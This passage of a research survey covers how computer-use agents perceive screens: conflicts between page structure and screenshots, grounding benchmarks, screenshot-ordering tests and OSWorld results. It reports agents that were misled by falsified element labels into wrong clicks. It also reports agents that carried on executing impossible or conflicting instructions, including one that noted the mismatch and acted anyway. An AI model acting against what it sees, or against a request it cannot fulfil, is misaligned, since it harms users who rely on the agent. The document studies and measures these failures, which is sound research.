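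OS-Atlas-7B is a specialist model trained to act on interfaces. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to use an interface's structure makes it rely on that structure. That is plausible, but they didn't test OS-Atlas-7B as it was before that training.

### Tracing the error to one copied value

Zhang and colleagues used an ablation to find out what in the structure changes the answer. In web probes where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered with the false value from the structure, they set to zero only the vectors of the tokens that spelled that value. The answer switched to the value on the screen in 63% of cases, compared with 3% when they zeroed the same number of random tokens in the structure. The corresponding figures were 56% and 5% for OS-Atlas-7B, and 30% and 8% for InternVL3-8B.

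In text conflicts, then, the error often depends on one string, which the model copies, and hardly at all on the rest of the structure. This is partly expected, because deleting the only support for an answer should make that answer less likely. The test also compared only two options, so a model that dropped the false value chose the true one by default. The models' accuracy from pixels alone is better evidence that they had the right value available. On desktop graphics, the same ablation switched only 5% of answers, and nobody has found what causes the errors there.

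Relying on structure can also be sensible. In a further 180 probes, the researchers blurred the control until Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B got 54% and 59% right, close to guessing. With the correct structure added, they got 95% and 100%. This fits the Bayesian account, in which models give more weight to the clearer source, but it doesn't justify overriding text that a model can read well.

### How the action format decides which source wins

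Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model clicks the right element when the text in its element list contradicts the screenshot. They used AndroidWorld, an Android emulator with ordinary apps, and MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks in a real browser. The model had to click the element with a given label by choosing its number from a list of each element's text and coordinates. The researchers swapped the text of the target and another element in the list but left the screenshot and coordinates correct.

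Before the swap, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B got at most 5% of clicks wrong. After it, they got 91% to 100% wrong, mostly by choosing the element mislabelled in the structure. When the researchers carried out 36 of these taps on the emulator, 25 led to the wrong page.

These rates are much higher than those for questions about the screen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the structure on 41% of the web-text questions and on 100% of the MiniWoB++ clicks. The probes differ, but the clicks also require more steps. To follow the screenshot, a model has to find the button in the image, estimate its position and find the list entry with matching coordinates. Looking up the label in the list is much easier, but it gives the wrong number.

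A test of gpt-5.4 on 120 web conflicts supports this reading. The model clicked the wrong element 65% of the time when its stated belief followed the structure, and 26% of the time when its belief correctly followed the pixels. In all other cases it reported that it couldn't find the element, so it never clicked the right one, even when its belief was correct.

The researchers then kept Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 256 AndroidWorld probes fixed and changed only how the model had to name its target:

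| Action format | Error when inputs agree | Followed the false structure | Error when inputs conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinate | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Element ID | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Number in a list | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Text label | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Coordinates protect this model from false text, but it is bad at pointing. If a share $p$ of screens contains such a conflict, coordinates and list numbers produce equal error rates when

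$$0.43(1-p) + 0.50p = 0.04(1-p) + 0.95p$$

which gives $p \approx 0.46$. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would therefore do better with list numbers unless nearly half of its actions involved a conflict. Models trained to point change the calculation. UGround-7B, which outputs coordinates, made errors on about 6% of MiniWoB++ probes when the inputs agreed and 5% when they conflicted. Against Qwen2.5-VL-7B choosing list numbers, it comes out ahead once conflicts affect more than about 5% of actions.

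Larger models can also point inaccurately. In *D-GARA* (2025), a robustness test for agents, Gemini 2.5's success rate fell by almost 35% when the model had to infer coordinates from the screenshot instead of taking them from the app's structure.

Having a model answer with coordinates also doesn't stop it from trying to click elements that aren't on the screen if it still receives the interface structure. When the researchers added an entry to the structure for an element that wasn't on the screen and asked for a click on it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave coordinates for it 84% of the time and OS-Atlas-7B did so every time.

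An agent that selects controls by their list numbers can't choose one that the list omits. *Probe to Act* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of websites. A standard Qwen3-VL-8B agent completed 24.6% of tasks. When the researchers randomly removed 30% of the interactive elements from the structure, along with their numbered boxes, it completed 16.0%, although every control was still visible and working. They also trained a version that could draw a box around an unlisted control and give it a temporary number. With 30% of elements missing, this version completed 27.1% of tasks, compared with 22.3% without that ability.

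### Why one wrong first step usually ruined an episode

After a wrong click, an agent gets a new observation and might correct itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three open models, each in 62 MiniWoB++ episodes of up to six clicks. In one condition, the structure was false only at the first step.

The models completed 77% to 86% of episodes when all inputs were true, but 21% to 29% when the structure was false at the first step. When their first click followed the false structure, they still completed 41% to 63% of the episodes that normally need one click, but at most 3% of those that need two or more.

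It is unclear how much this result reflects the models' ability to recover, because 30 of the 62 episodes came from a task that requires clicking buttons in a set order, where a wrong first click may be impossible to undo. Office software, by contrast, usually has an undo command or a back button. The result does show that a single false value can ruin a task even if everything the agent sees afterwards is correct.

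### Four ways to run the agent, compared

Zhang and colleagues compared an agent without protection with three remedies on the same click probes:

- A **pixel-priority prompt** tells the model to trust the screenshot.
- A **certificate check** crops the picture around the proposed element and asks whether it shows the goal. If it doesn't, the agent refuses to click.
- A **consistency gate** makes the same check, but when it fails, the agent searches the other elements for one whose pixels do show the goal.

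On MiniWoB++ with swapped text, the results for four open models were:

| Method | Clicked the mislabelled element | Total error | Refused | Extra model calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0% | 0 |
| Pixel-priority prompt | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 96–100% | 59–77% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 0% | 1.8–2.0 |

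The prompt had almost no effect here, though a similar cue had largely corrected gpt-5.4's answers about the screen. The two tests used different models, but the format is a likely reason for the difference, since the model still has to pick a number from the false list.

The certificate check looks useless when measured by total error, because total error counts a refusal as a failure. It would be valuable before an action such as deleting a file or sending money, where stopping is much better than clicking the wrong button. But its false alarms raised the error rate to as much as 48% on AndroidWorld screens where nothing conflicted.

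The consistency gate was the only method that reduced both wrong clicks and total error, but it still failed on more than half of the conflicts. On the denser AndroidWorld screens it needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra calls per action and left error at 68% to 94%. It also relies on the coordinates in the structure, so it would check the wrong part of the screenshot if the page had moved.

*Probe to Act* offers evidence that such checks can improve success on whole tasks. Its agents can draw a listed element's box on the screenshot, or crop that area, before acting. Li and colleagues report that prompting Gemini 3 Flash to do this raised its success rate on VisualWebArena from 42.4% to 48.7% and the number of images per task from 13.2 to 20.7. With the same prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell from 24.6% to 18.0%, and it improved only after training.

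### Which agents face this problem

An agent that receives only screenshots can't copy a false value from the structure. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) say the computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI work mainly from screenshots. Among open-source agents, they say Browser Use reads the page's code and AutoGen's browser agent relies on the accessibility tree. For the screenshot agents, the results above matter less than those on perception and pointing.

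The division isn't strict, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer developers one option that uses screenshots and mouse actions and another that reads a page's text and controls. *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (Roselli, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its ChatGPT Atlas browser uses ARIA tags, the labels that developers add for screen readers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write code with a library such as PyAutoGUI or Playwright. PyAutoGUI code typically clicks at coordinates, while Playwright code can select an element by its label, so the choice of library could affect which source the agent follows when the screenshot and the structure disagree.

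Agents that work from screenshots without the page structure can also miss controls. On one of Kang and colleagues' test pages, a button appeared only when the mouse was over a panel. Browser Use and AutoGen clicked it, but the three companies' screenshot agents did not.

The closed models Zhang and colleagues tested were all OpenAI models older than GPT-6, and they answered 310 of the probes in June 2026. The click tests used almost only open models. The size of the effect in today's leading agents is therefore unknown, though it could affect any agent that picks targets from a faulty list.

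### Instructions that don't fit the screen

A request can also conflict with what is on the screen, and then the right action may be to stop. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, built ConflictGUI to test this. It has 2,364 ordinary instructions from three sets of Android tasks and two kinds of altered ones:

- 1,122 instructions contradict themselves, such as one to click a calculator's AC button to save the results.
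- 1,174 conflict with the screen, such as one to select the item under $500 when the only item costs $842.03.

Two AI models wrote the altered instructions and people checked them. An agent passes an altered item only if it stops and reports failure. The researchers also counted false executions, in which the agent takes the same type of action that the original instruction required. For conflicts with the screen, the results were:

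| Model | Stopped | Acted anyway | Stopped, with a prompt to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 74.4% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 70.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.4% | 66.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.2% | 68.4% | 42.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.0% | 77.2% | 23.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 2.0% | 83.2% | 4.0% |

Stopping isn't always the best response to these items. If a user asks for the red mail icon and the only mail icon is blue, many people would want the agent to click it. If a user asks for the second product and the screen shows one, scrolling down is reasonable, but it counts as a failure to stop. The table therefore overstates how often the models did something harmful.

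Most of these failures also aren't clearly multimodal. Averaged over the ten models tested, agents stopped for 8.9% of self-contradictory instructions, which they could recognise without the screenshot, and for 5.4% of conflicts with the screen. Both rates are low, which points to a general tendency to carry on, much like that of the agent in *Just Do It!?* (2025) that kept scrolling for a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago". GPT-5's rate rose from 1.1% to 48.4% after a short reminder, which also suggests that it could detect many of the conflicts but didn't treat them as a reason to stop.

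The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, ConflictGuard, combines the reminder with a change inside the model. They used 600 pairs of possible and impossible instructions to find directions in the model's internal vectors that separate the two. When the current vector $h$ is similar enough to one of these directions, the software adds another vector $v$, which makes stopping more likely:

$$h' = h + m\alpha v$$

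Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $m$ is 1 if the model's vectors indicate a conflict and 0 otherwise. Across five open models, the average rate of stopping on both kinds of conflict rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. The condition is essential because UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success on ordinary instructions fell to 29.2% when the researchers added the vector every time. The method requires access to a model's internals, so users of closed models can apply only the reminder.

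The gains were smaller in longer tasks, where a conflict appears only after several steps. In one, the user wants a canvas of 1024 by 1024 pixels, but the drawing app offers only a square of 1920 by 1920. Qwen3-VL-8B noted that no option matched the requested size and clicked the square anyway. It had correctly compared the request with the screen but still took the wrong action. Over 50 of these longer tasks, the model stopped in 2% without help, 12% with the reminder and 36% with ConflictGuard.

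## Single-step tests of finding a control and recognising a change

An agent can click the wrong thing even when the screenshot, the structure and the instruction all agree, because it can't find the right control on a crowded screen. It can also click the right control and then misjudge what happened. Researchers test both skills one step at a time. They give a model one to five screenshots, ask for a point or a short answer, and compare the response with a box someone drew or a recording of what a person did.

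No software runs during most of these tests, so an error can't come from a slow computer or a poor plan. But the tests score only a first attempt, so an agent gets no credit if it would have missed a button, noticed and clicked again, or if it would have zoomed in first. Most also accept only one action even when several would work.

### Small targets on large screens

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of pointing to controls in professional software. People with at least five years' experience of a program did their normal work while a capture tool ran in the background. When they pressed a shortcut, the tool took a screenshot, and they drew a box around a control and wrote an instruction for it, such as "delete file or folder". At least two annotators checked each item. The set has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from programs such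 as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB.

The model receives the instruction and the whole screenshot, and it answers with a point. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the box around the target control, and a near miss counts the same as a click on the wrong side of the screen.

The boxes fill 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, an earlier test that used cropped images. Most of the experts had screens larger than 1920 by 1080, and Li and colleagues turned off display scaling, so controls took up as few pixels as possible. The largest screenshots measure 5120 by 2880 pixels, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agent training that uses the benchmark.

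On a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, a target of average area covers

$$0.0007 \times 3840 \times 2160 \approx 5{,}800 \text{ pixels}$$

which is a square 76 pixels wide. If the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1456 by 819, the limit for some Claude models, everything becomes 0.38 times as wide. The square is then 29 pixels wide, or about the size of one 28-pixel token.

Toolbar icons are often much smaller than this average. An icon 24 pixels wide shrinks to 9 pixels and fills about a tenth of one token. Pointing also becomes less precise, because each pixel in the shrunken image stands for 2.6 pixels on the screen. If the model's answer is 5 pixels from the icon's centre in the shrunken image, the click lands 13 pixels from the centre on the screen, just outside the icon.

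### What zooming adds

When ScreenSpot-Pro came out, OS-Atlas-7B had the highest score, 18.9%, and GPT-4o got 0.8%. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of giving OS-Atlas-7B a closer look, without any further training:

| Method | Targets with text | Icons only | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the full screenshot | 28.1% | 4.0% | 18.9% |
| Second look at a crop around the first guess | 55.7% | 15.1% | 40.2% |
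| Search guided by GPT-4o | 64.1% | 22.4% | 48.1% |

The model could evidently recognise many targets that it had missed in the full screenshot. The second row used crops of 1024 by 1024 pixels. With crops of 512 by 512, the score fell to 25.1%, probably because the model could no longer see enough of the target's surroundings.

A crop doesn't help if the first guess was far off. In one example, the model's first guess for "delete file or folder" was in a code editor behind the file window, so the crop showed the wrong program. In the guided search, GPT-4o suggests where the control is likely to be, and OS-Atlas-7B searches that area. GPT-4o could locate hardly any controls itself, but it could suggest where to search based on how programs are usually laid out, for instance that a "new" button is often near a "delete" button.

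Icons remained hard even with guided search. Li and colleagues counted a target as an icon only if it had no text label, so the model has to know what the picture means in that program, and magnifying it doesn't help with that.

Later models learned during training to zoom in. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models to narrow their focus in steps. The version built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and the version built on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 26.8% to 38.7%. These are small models from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how the largest models of 2026 perform.

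Newer scores are often hard to compare. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, a guide from the makers of the MAI-UI agent, says that technical reports rarely give the image resolution, the prompt or whether the model could zoom. Those details matter a great deal, since OS-Atlas-7B has scores of both 18.9% and 48.1%.

### Finding a slider and setting it

Once a model has found a button, it only has to click it, but with a slider it must also set the right value. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,209 screenshots from desktop, web and mobile software, each with an exact goal, such as moving a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%. The model gives one point for where the control is and another for where it would act, which for a drag is where it would release the mouse.

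UGround-7B, a model trained to point at interface elements, did best of eight. It found the control 53.0% of the time and the right place to act 22.8% of the time. The difference depended heavily on the type of control:

| Control | UGround-7B: found it | UGround-7B: right place to act | Gemini 2.5 Flash: found it | Gemini 2.5 Flash: right place to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus and minus buttons | 96.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
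| Switch | 64.1% | 71.8% | 66.7% | 53.8% |
| Checkbox | 72.2% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 22.2% |
| Slider | 82.1% | 0.0% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Point on a chart | 73.7% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 2.6% |

A model can act directly on a switch, but to set a slider to 77.7% it has to work out how far along the track that value is. UGround-7B never got this right.

Gemini 2.5 Flash found the right place on web pages more often when asked in two stages. It first described the target and drew a box around it, then received both as a hint, which raised its success rate from 11.8% to 27.2%. The description alone had almost no effect. The model could thus locate some targets that it missed when it had to give a point immediately.

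The table may cover only part of the data. Its slider percentages all fit a sample of 95, although the benchmark contains 291 sliders. The table also lists seven types of control, including dropdowns and date pickers, on which every model scored zero even for finding the control. That is hard to believe for dropdowns, so the zeros may represent missing results.

Ji and colleagues also did not carry out the actions. They judged the final value from annotations, so FineState-Bench tests whether a model can pick the right spot on a still image. A working agent could drag the slider roughly into place, check the value and correct it with the arrow keys, or type the number into a box beside it. The benchmark counts these attempts as failures if the first point is wrong.

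### Reading the screen or remembering the layout

A model might click correctly because it sees the button or because such buttons are usually in the same place. *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on steps that open agents had got right. The researchers blacked out the target, or erased it and filled the gap from the neighbouring pixels, and checked whether the agent still clicked there. In another test, they cropped the screenshot to the quarter containing the target, which kept it visible but changed its position in the image.

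| Model | Success lost, target blacked out | Success lost, target erased | Clicked near the old spot after erasing | Success lost, screen cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-8B | 7.4 points | 7.7 points | 98.7% | 96.2 points |
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 | 1.8 | 97.2% | 47.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.9 | 27.2 | 64.7% | 56.6 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 49.8 | 36.4 | 56.0% | 42.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 43.5 | 41.0 | 54.8% | 38.9 |

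Cheng and colleagues conclude that these agents often rely more on memory than on reasoning. The evidence is very strong for OS-Genesis-8B, which gave nearly the same coordinates after the crop as before it 95.6% of the time, although the button had moved.

The evidence for the other agents is mixed. A black rectangle marks exactly where the button was. Even after a clean erasure, a person could work out where the missing key on a number pad should be from the rest of the screen, without remembering its position. After the crop, the other four agents in the table repeated their old coordinates less than 2% of the time, so they were responding to the new image. Their scores still fell by 39 to 57 points, perhaps because the crop removed context they needed.

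A model could also succeed without seeing the screen when the step instruction stated the action, such as waiting. Given only the instruction, UI-TARS-1.5-7B chose correctly in 97.8% of the steps that required waiting.

All of these agents are small open models from 2024 and 2025. Successful clicks in familiar apps can make such a model seem better at reading the screen than it is, in which case it would click less accurately on a redesigned layout.

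### Why noticing a miss matters

An agent that can tell when a click has failed doesn't need perfect aim. Suppose that it hits the right control with probability $p$, notices a miss with probability $d$, and tries again whenever it notices. If misses do no damage and each attempt is independent, its chance of eventually succeeding is

$$S = p + (1-p)\,d\,S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,d}$$

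With $p = 0.8$, an agent that notices half of its misses succeeds 89% of the time, and one that notices 90% of them succeeds 98% of the time. Over twenty such clicks, the first agent avoids a lasting error about 9% of the time and the second about 61%. These assumptions are generous, since an agent with poor aim may well repeat the same miss. Even so, two agents with the same pointing score can perform very differently in practice if one is better at recognising what changed.

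### Putting desktop screenshots in order

Pillai and colleagues built Desktop-Delta Bench to test this kind of recognition. On a Linux desktop, people did office jobs such as editing documents, filing invoices and attaching contracts to emails, while software recorded the screen and every input. The benchmark has 463 ordering items and 1,550 pairs of screenshots from before and after a single action.

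In an ordering item, the model has to put three shuffled screenshots, labelled A, B and C and often taken minutes apart, in chronological order. In 105 of the items, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording. The model has to leave it out, and the prompt doesn't indicate whether there is one. A model that guesses at random among the 12 possible answers gets 8.3% right.

Pillai and colleagues tested eight models in July 2026. The best score on items without a decoy was 65.1%, from Gemini 3.6 Flash at its medium reasoning setting. With the higher of each model's two settings and no description of the task, the results were:

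| Model | No decoy: all three in order | Decoy identified | Decoy identified and other two in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.8% | 91.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 87.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 86.7% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.0% | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 37.4% | 83.8% | 44.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.4% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Holo3.1-35B | 32.1% | 13.3% | 5.7% |
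| GLM-4.6V | 27.9% | 81.0% | 40.0% |

Once a model has removed the decoy, only two screenshots are left, and guessing would order them correctly half the time. The last two columns show that Claude Opus 4.8 removed the decoy in 86.7% of cases and also ordered the remaining pair correctly in 44.8%, so it succeeded on 52% of those pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash managed 65%. Models can therefore be good at spotting a screenshot that doesn't belong to the job and still order the other two little better than chance. The pairs left over in decoy items may be unusually hard, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than chance with three screenshots.

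Describing the task in the prompt had a similarly uneven effect. On average, it raised the share of decoys identified by 6.9 points but lowered ordering accuracy without a decoy by 2.2 points. More reasoning made little difference.

When GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 made errors, they often repeated the order in which they were given the screenshots (A, B, C). They did this in 38% to 46% of their errors, compared with about a sixth, or 17%, for an unbiased guesser that always ordered all three. They gave the reverse order in at most 5.5% of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash repeated the given order at rates close to or below 17%, so not all vision-language models have this tendency.

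Jobs in which the user's request changed partway through were the hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol got 45% of these right, compared with 93% of the jobs about unsafe or ambiguous requests, though there were only 30 of the latter. A late correction can return a document to something like an earlier state, so the last screenshot may not show the most finished-looking work.

Pillai and colleagues allowed up to three retries and kept the best result. If that meant several full attempts at every item, the scores are too high.

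### Working out which action happened

For the 1,550 pairs, the model sees the screen about a second before and after an action and has to say whether it was a click, a drag, a scroll, text entry or a key command. It also has to supply the details, such as the position of the click or the text typed. Pillai and colleagues score the type of action with F1, which combines precision $P$ (how often the model is right when it names that action) and recall $R$ (how many of the real cases it finds):

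$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best results for each type, which don't all come from the same model, were:

| Action | Share of pairs | Best F1 | Best share with exact details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 70.8% | 0.96 | not scored this way |
| Text entry | 8.7% | 0.95 | 84.4% |
| Drag | 11.1% | 0.76 | not scored this way |
| Scroll | 2.1% | 0.72 | 90.9% |
| Key command | 7.2% | 0.66 | 46.4% |

Clicks are so common that the gap in F1 between clicks and drags overstates the difference in how well models recognise them. A program that always answered "click" would get an F1 of 0.83 for clicks and zero for every other action.

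Pillai and colleagues report that models generally locate a drag well once they recognise it. Their standard is loose, because the widest margin they allow for both ends of a drag is 20% of the screen's diagonal, or about 440 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen. Recognising drags is still clearly a problem. Kimi K2.6 located clicks as accurately as any model, but its F1 for drags was at most 0.40.

Some of the difficulty comes from the screenshots. Two still images don't show the mouse moving, and different actions can have the same result, such as saving a file with a shortcut or from a menu. The reviewers tried to remove such cases and kept 1,550 of 2,732 candidate pairs. This filtering makes the labels fairer but leaves out many of the ambiguous changes an agent would face.

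Unlike these models, an agent also knows which action it requested and in what order its screenshots arrived. It needs to judge whether the action worked, which Desktop-Delta Bench tests only indirectly. A model could be poor at guessing a key command from its effect but still be able to check the effect of a command it has just sent.

### The same skills on web pages

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGUI*, built a similar test from recordings of people using websites, with 1,000 items for each of three tasks. They tested 28 models and model versions, and Gemini 3 Flash did best on all three:

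- It put three to five screenshots in the right order 58.3% of the time, against 8.0% for guessing.
- It recognised whether an action was a click, typing or a selection 75.0% of the time, against 33.3%.
- It picked the next screen from two candidates 83.6% of the time, against 50%.

The last score depends on where the wrong candidate comes from. Gemini 3 Flash was right 99.7% of the time when the wrong candidate came from a different recording, but only 67.9% of the time when it was a later screen from the same recording. Many models were close to 50% in the second case. GPT-5-mini scored 38.7%, below chance, which suggests that it tended to prefer the screen where more work had been done.

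As in the desktop decoy tests, models working on websites find it much easier to tell that a screen belongs to a task than to tell when in the task it appeared. An old screenshot from an agent's own task is therefore more likely to mislead it than one from another program.

The main scores probably understate what the models can do, because Yang and colleagues shrank every screenshot to at most 512 pixels on its longer side. At that size, a 12-pixel letter on a 1920-pixel screen is about 3 pixels tall. Doubling the limit improved action recognition in all eight Qwen models they retested, and ordering in seven. It didn't consistently help the models tell the next screen from a later one, so blur is unlikely to be the main cause of that weakness.

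The recordings also limit which answers count as correct. A later screen might be reachable in one step by a route the recorded person didn't take, but a model that picked that screen would still be marked wrong.

### What happens between screenshots

In all these tests, someone other than the model chose which moments to capture. Sager and colleagues found that developers commonly assume the screen stays the same between an agent's actions. In *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, Li and Shi (2026) put the usual gap between screenshots at 3 to 5 seconds. In that time, a message can appear and vanish, or a pop-up can move before the model clicks.

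Li and Shi built software that checks the screen about three times a second and saves up to five changed frames per step. It also transcribes speech and has the model write a short note at each step about what is new. These notes stay in the model's input after the images are removed. Li and Shi tested the software on 100 short browser tasks involving videos, phone calls, live dashboards and disappearing messages. These are whole tasks of up to 15 steps, but comparing versions of the software helps to isolate the effect of what the model could observe.

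Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38 tasks with ordinary screenshots and 82 with everything switched on. Two repeat runs of the full version gave 78 and 76. The gain built up like this:

| What the model received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One screenshot per step | 38 |
| Plus a structured text record with a list of page elements | 57 |
| Plus frames from between steps | 58 |
| Plus speech transcripts | 64 |
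| Plus its own written notes | 82 |

Nearly half of the gain came from the text record, which contains nothing about what happened between screenshots. When the model only received the extra frames, it completed one more task. With transcripts and notes on, it completed 10 fewer tasks without the frames. So the frames were useful mainly when the model put what it saw into words. When Li and Shi had the model write the notes and then deleted them, it completed 74 tasks, which suggests that writing them helped even when the model couldn't reread them.

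Extra images can also make a model perform worse. Gemini 3 Flash went from completing 36 tasks to 45 with the full software, but to 57 when the extra frames were left out. Li and Shi traced the loss to the number of images, which made the model's actions less accurate whatever the images showed. Most models also did worse at games because the extra processing slowed their reactions.

In one task, five customer reviews rotate on a web page and the agent has to count those that contain the word "excellent". No single screenshot shows them all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked through the reviews, kept notes and gave the correct count of two. An agent with ordinary screenshots could do the same by looking again until it had seen every review, but looking again would not help with a warning that disappears before the next screenshot.

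## Whole tasks on live computers

A whole-task benchmark gives an agent a working computer and a job to do, then checks whether the job is done. The agent chooses where to look, can correct its own mistakes, and must deal with the consequences of any it misses. The score measures how often a model in a particular harness finishes that kind of job. It doesn't show which step went wrong. It also doesn't show whether the agent used the screen, because an agent can do many office jobs by writing code.

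### How OSWorld runs and checks a task

The best-known benchmark of this kind is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* has 369 tasks, but evaluators may leave out eight that depend on Google Drive. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, describes how a task runs:

1. Software starts a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, running the Ubuntu version of Linux. For some tasks it also opens the relevant program and file.
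2. The agent receives an instruction, such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."
3. The agent observes the machine through screenshots or the accessibility tree, and writes short Python commands that move the mouse and press keys.
4. When the agent stops, a checking program written for that task compares the final state of the machine with the target. For the slides, it could open the saved presentation and look for the two copies.

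Each task is scored pass or fail, regardless of the route the agent takes. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those by saying so. Most of the others are small. Half need no more than six clicks, text entries or key presses, and people took a median of two minutes per task.

Checking only the final state is fair to agents that find an unusual but valid route, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Epoch AI judged that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands, and that in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. For example, an agent can fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it by writing a few lines of Python, without finding any of the cells on the screen. Success on nearly half of the tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use a graphical interface. Epoch AI also found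 serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

### From 12% to 86%

In 2024, the best model completed about 12% of OSWorld's tasks, while the students who provided the human baseline completed 72%. In XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the group announced a corrected version that changed most of the instructions and checks, so later scores aren't strictly comparable with the 12%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, includes these scores for models that used screenshots and had no separate coding tool:

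| Date of result | Model | Step limit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI computer-use-preview | 50 | 31.3% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

The highest score on the full leaderboard was 90.2%, from an agent that could also run code.

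Some of the progress came from the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks when limited to 15 steps and 62.9% when limited to 100. R&D World (2026) lists the laboratories' self-reported scores from June 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. According to R&D World, Anthropic's figures reflect a repaired zoom tool and a higher output limit.

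Better grounding also contributed. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of tasks on its own and 51.0% when Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate controls, did the pointing. The harness also changed, so grounding may not account for the whole 28-point gain, but it was evidently a major obstacle for a model that could already plan. Grounding is a smaller obstacle now; OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra finds 92.7% of the controls in ScreenSpot-Pro without tools.

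### Longer jobs and more checks

The original OSWorld used short tasks, so scores near 85% did not show that agents had nearly mastered desktop work. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 108 longer tasks. Annotators estimated that the median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 in the original. Nearly two thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or services.

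The team built 31 websites that stand in for email, banking, team chat and similar services, so it could reset them before each run and inspect them afterwards. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent has to ask for missing information from a simulated user, which is a language model given a fixed set of facts.

Each task has about 27 checks on the final state. If $s_i$ is the share of the credit that an agent earns on task $i$, the two scores over $N$ tasks are

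$$\text{binary} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* uses the same definitions and notes that the checks carry different weights. Programs determine most of the credit, and a language model determines about 11.5%, for questions such as whether an edited image meets the request.

Yuan and colleagues tagged the tasks with ten kinds of difficulty, and most tasks have more than one:

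| Difficulty | What the agent has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | Reconcile facts from several documents, sites or messages | 46 |
| Visual-spatial precision | Locate, place or align things exactly | 45 |
| Implicit-state inference | Find information that the request leaves out | 43 |
| Multi-item state tracking | Keep many rows, records or events correct | 43 |
| Conflict disambiguation | Decide which of several conflicting sources counts | 39 |
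| Multimodal editing | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 |
| Tutorial following | Adapt a guide, video or earlier example | 22 |
| Dynamic environment | Change the plan when new messages arrive | 10 |
| Streaming interaction | Act on a screen that keeps changing | 6 |
| Proactive interaction | Notice a gap or problem and ask the user | 6 |

Several of these have little to do with combining text and images. For example, cross-source reasoning can mean comparing an email with a bank statement, both of which are text.

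### Results at launch

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, 20.6% binary and 54.8% partial. These are the launch results for six models beside their scores on OSWorld-Verified:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, binary | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
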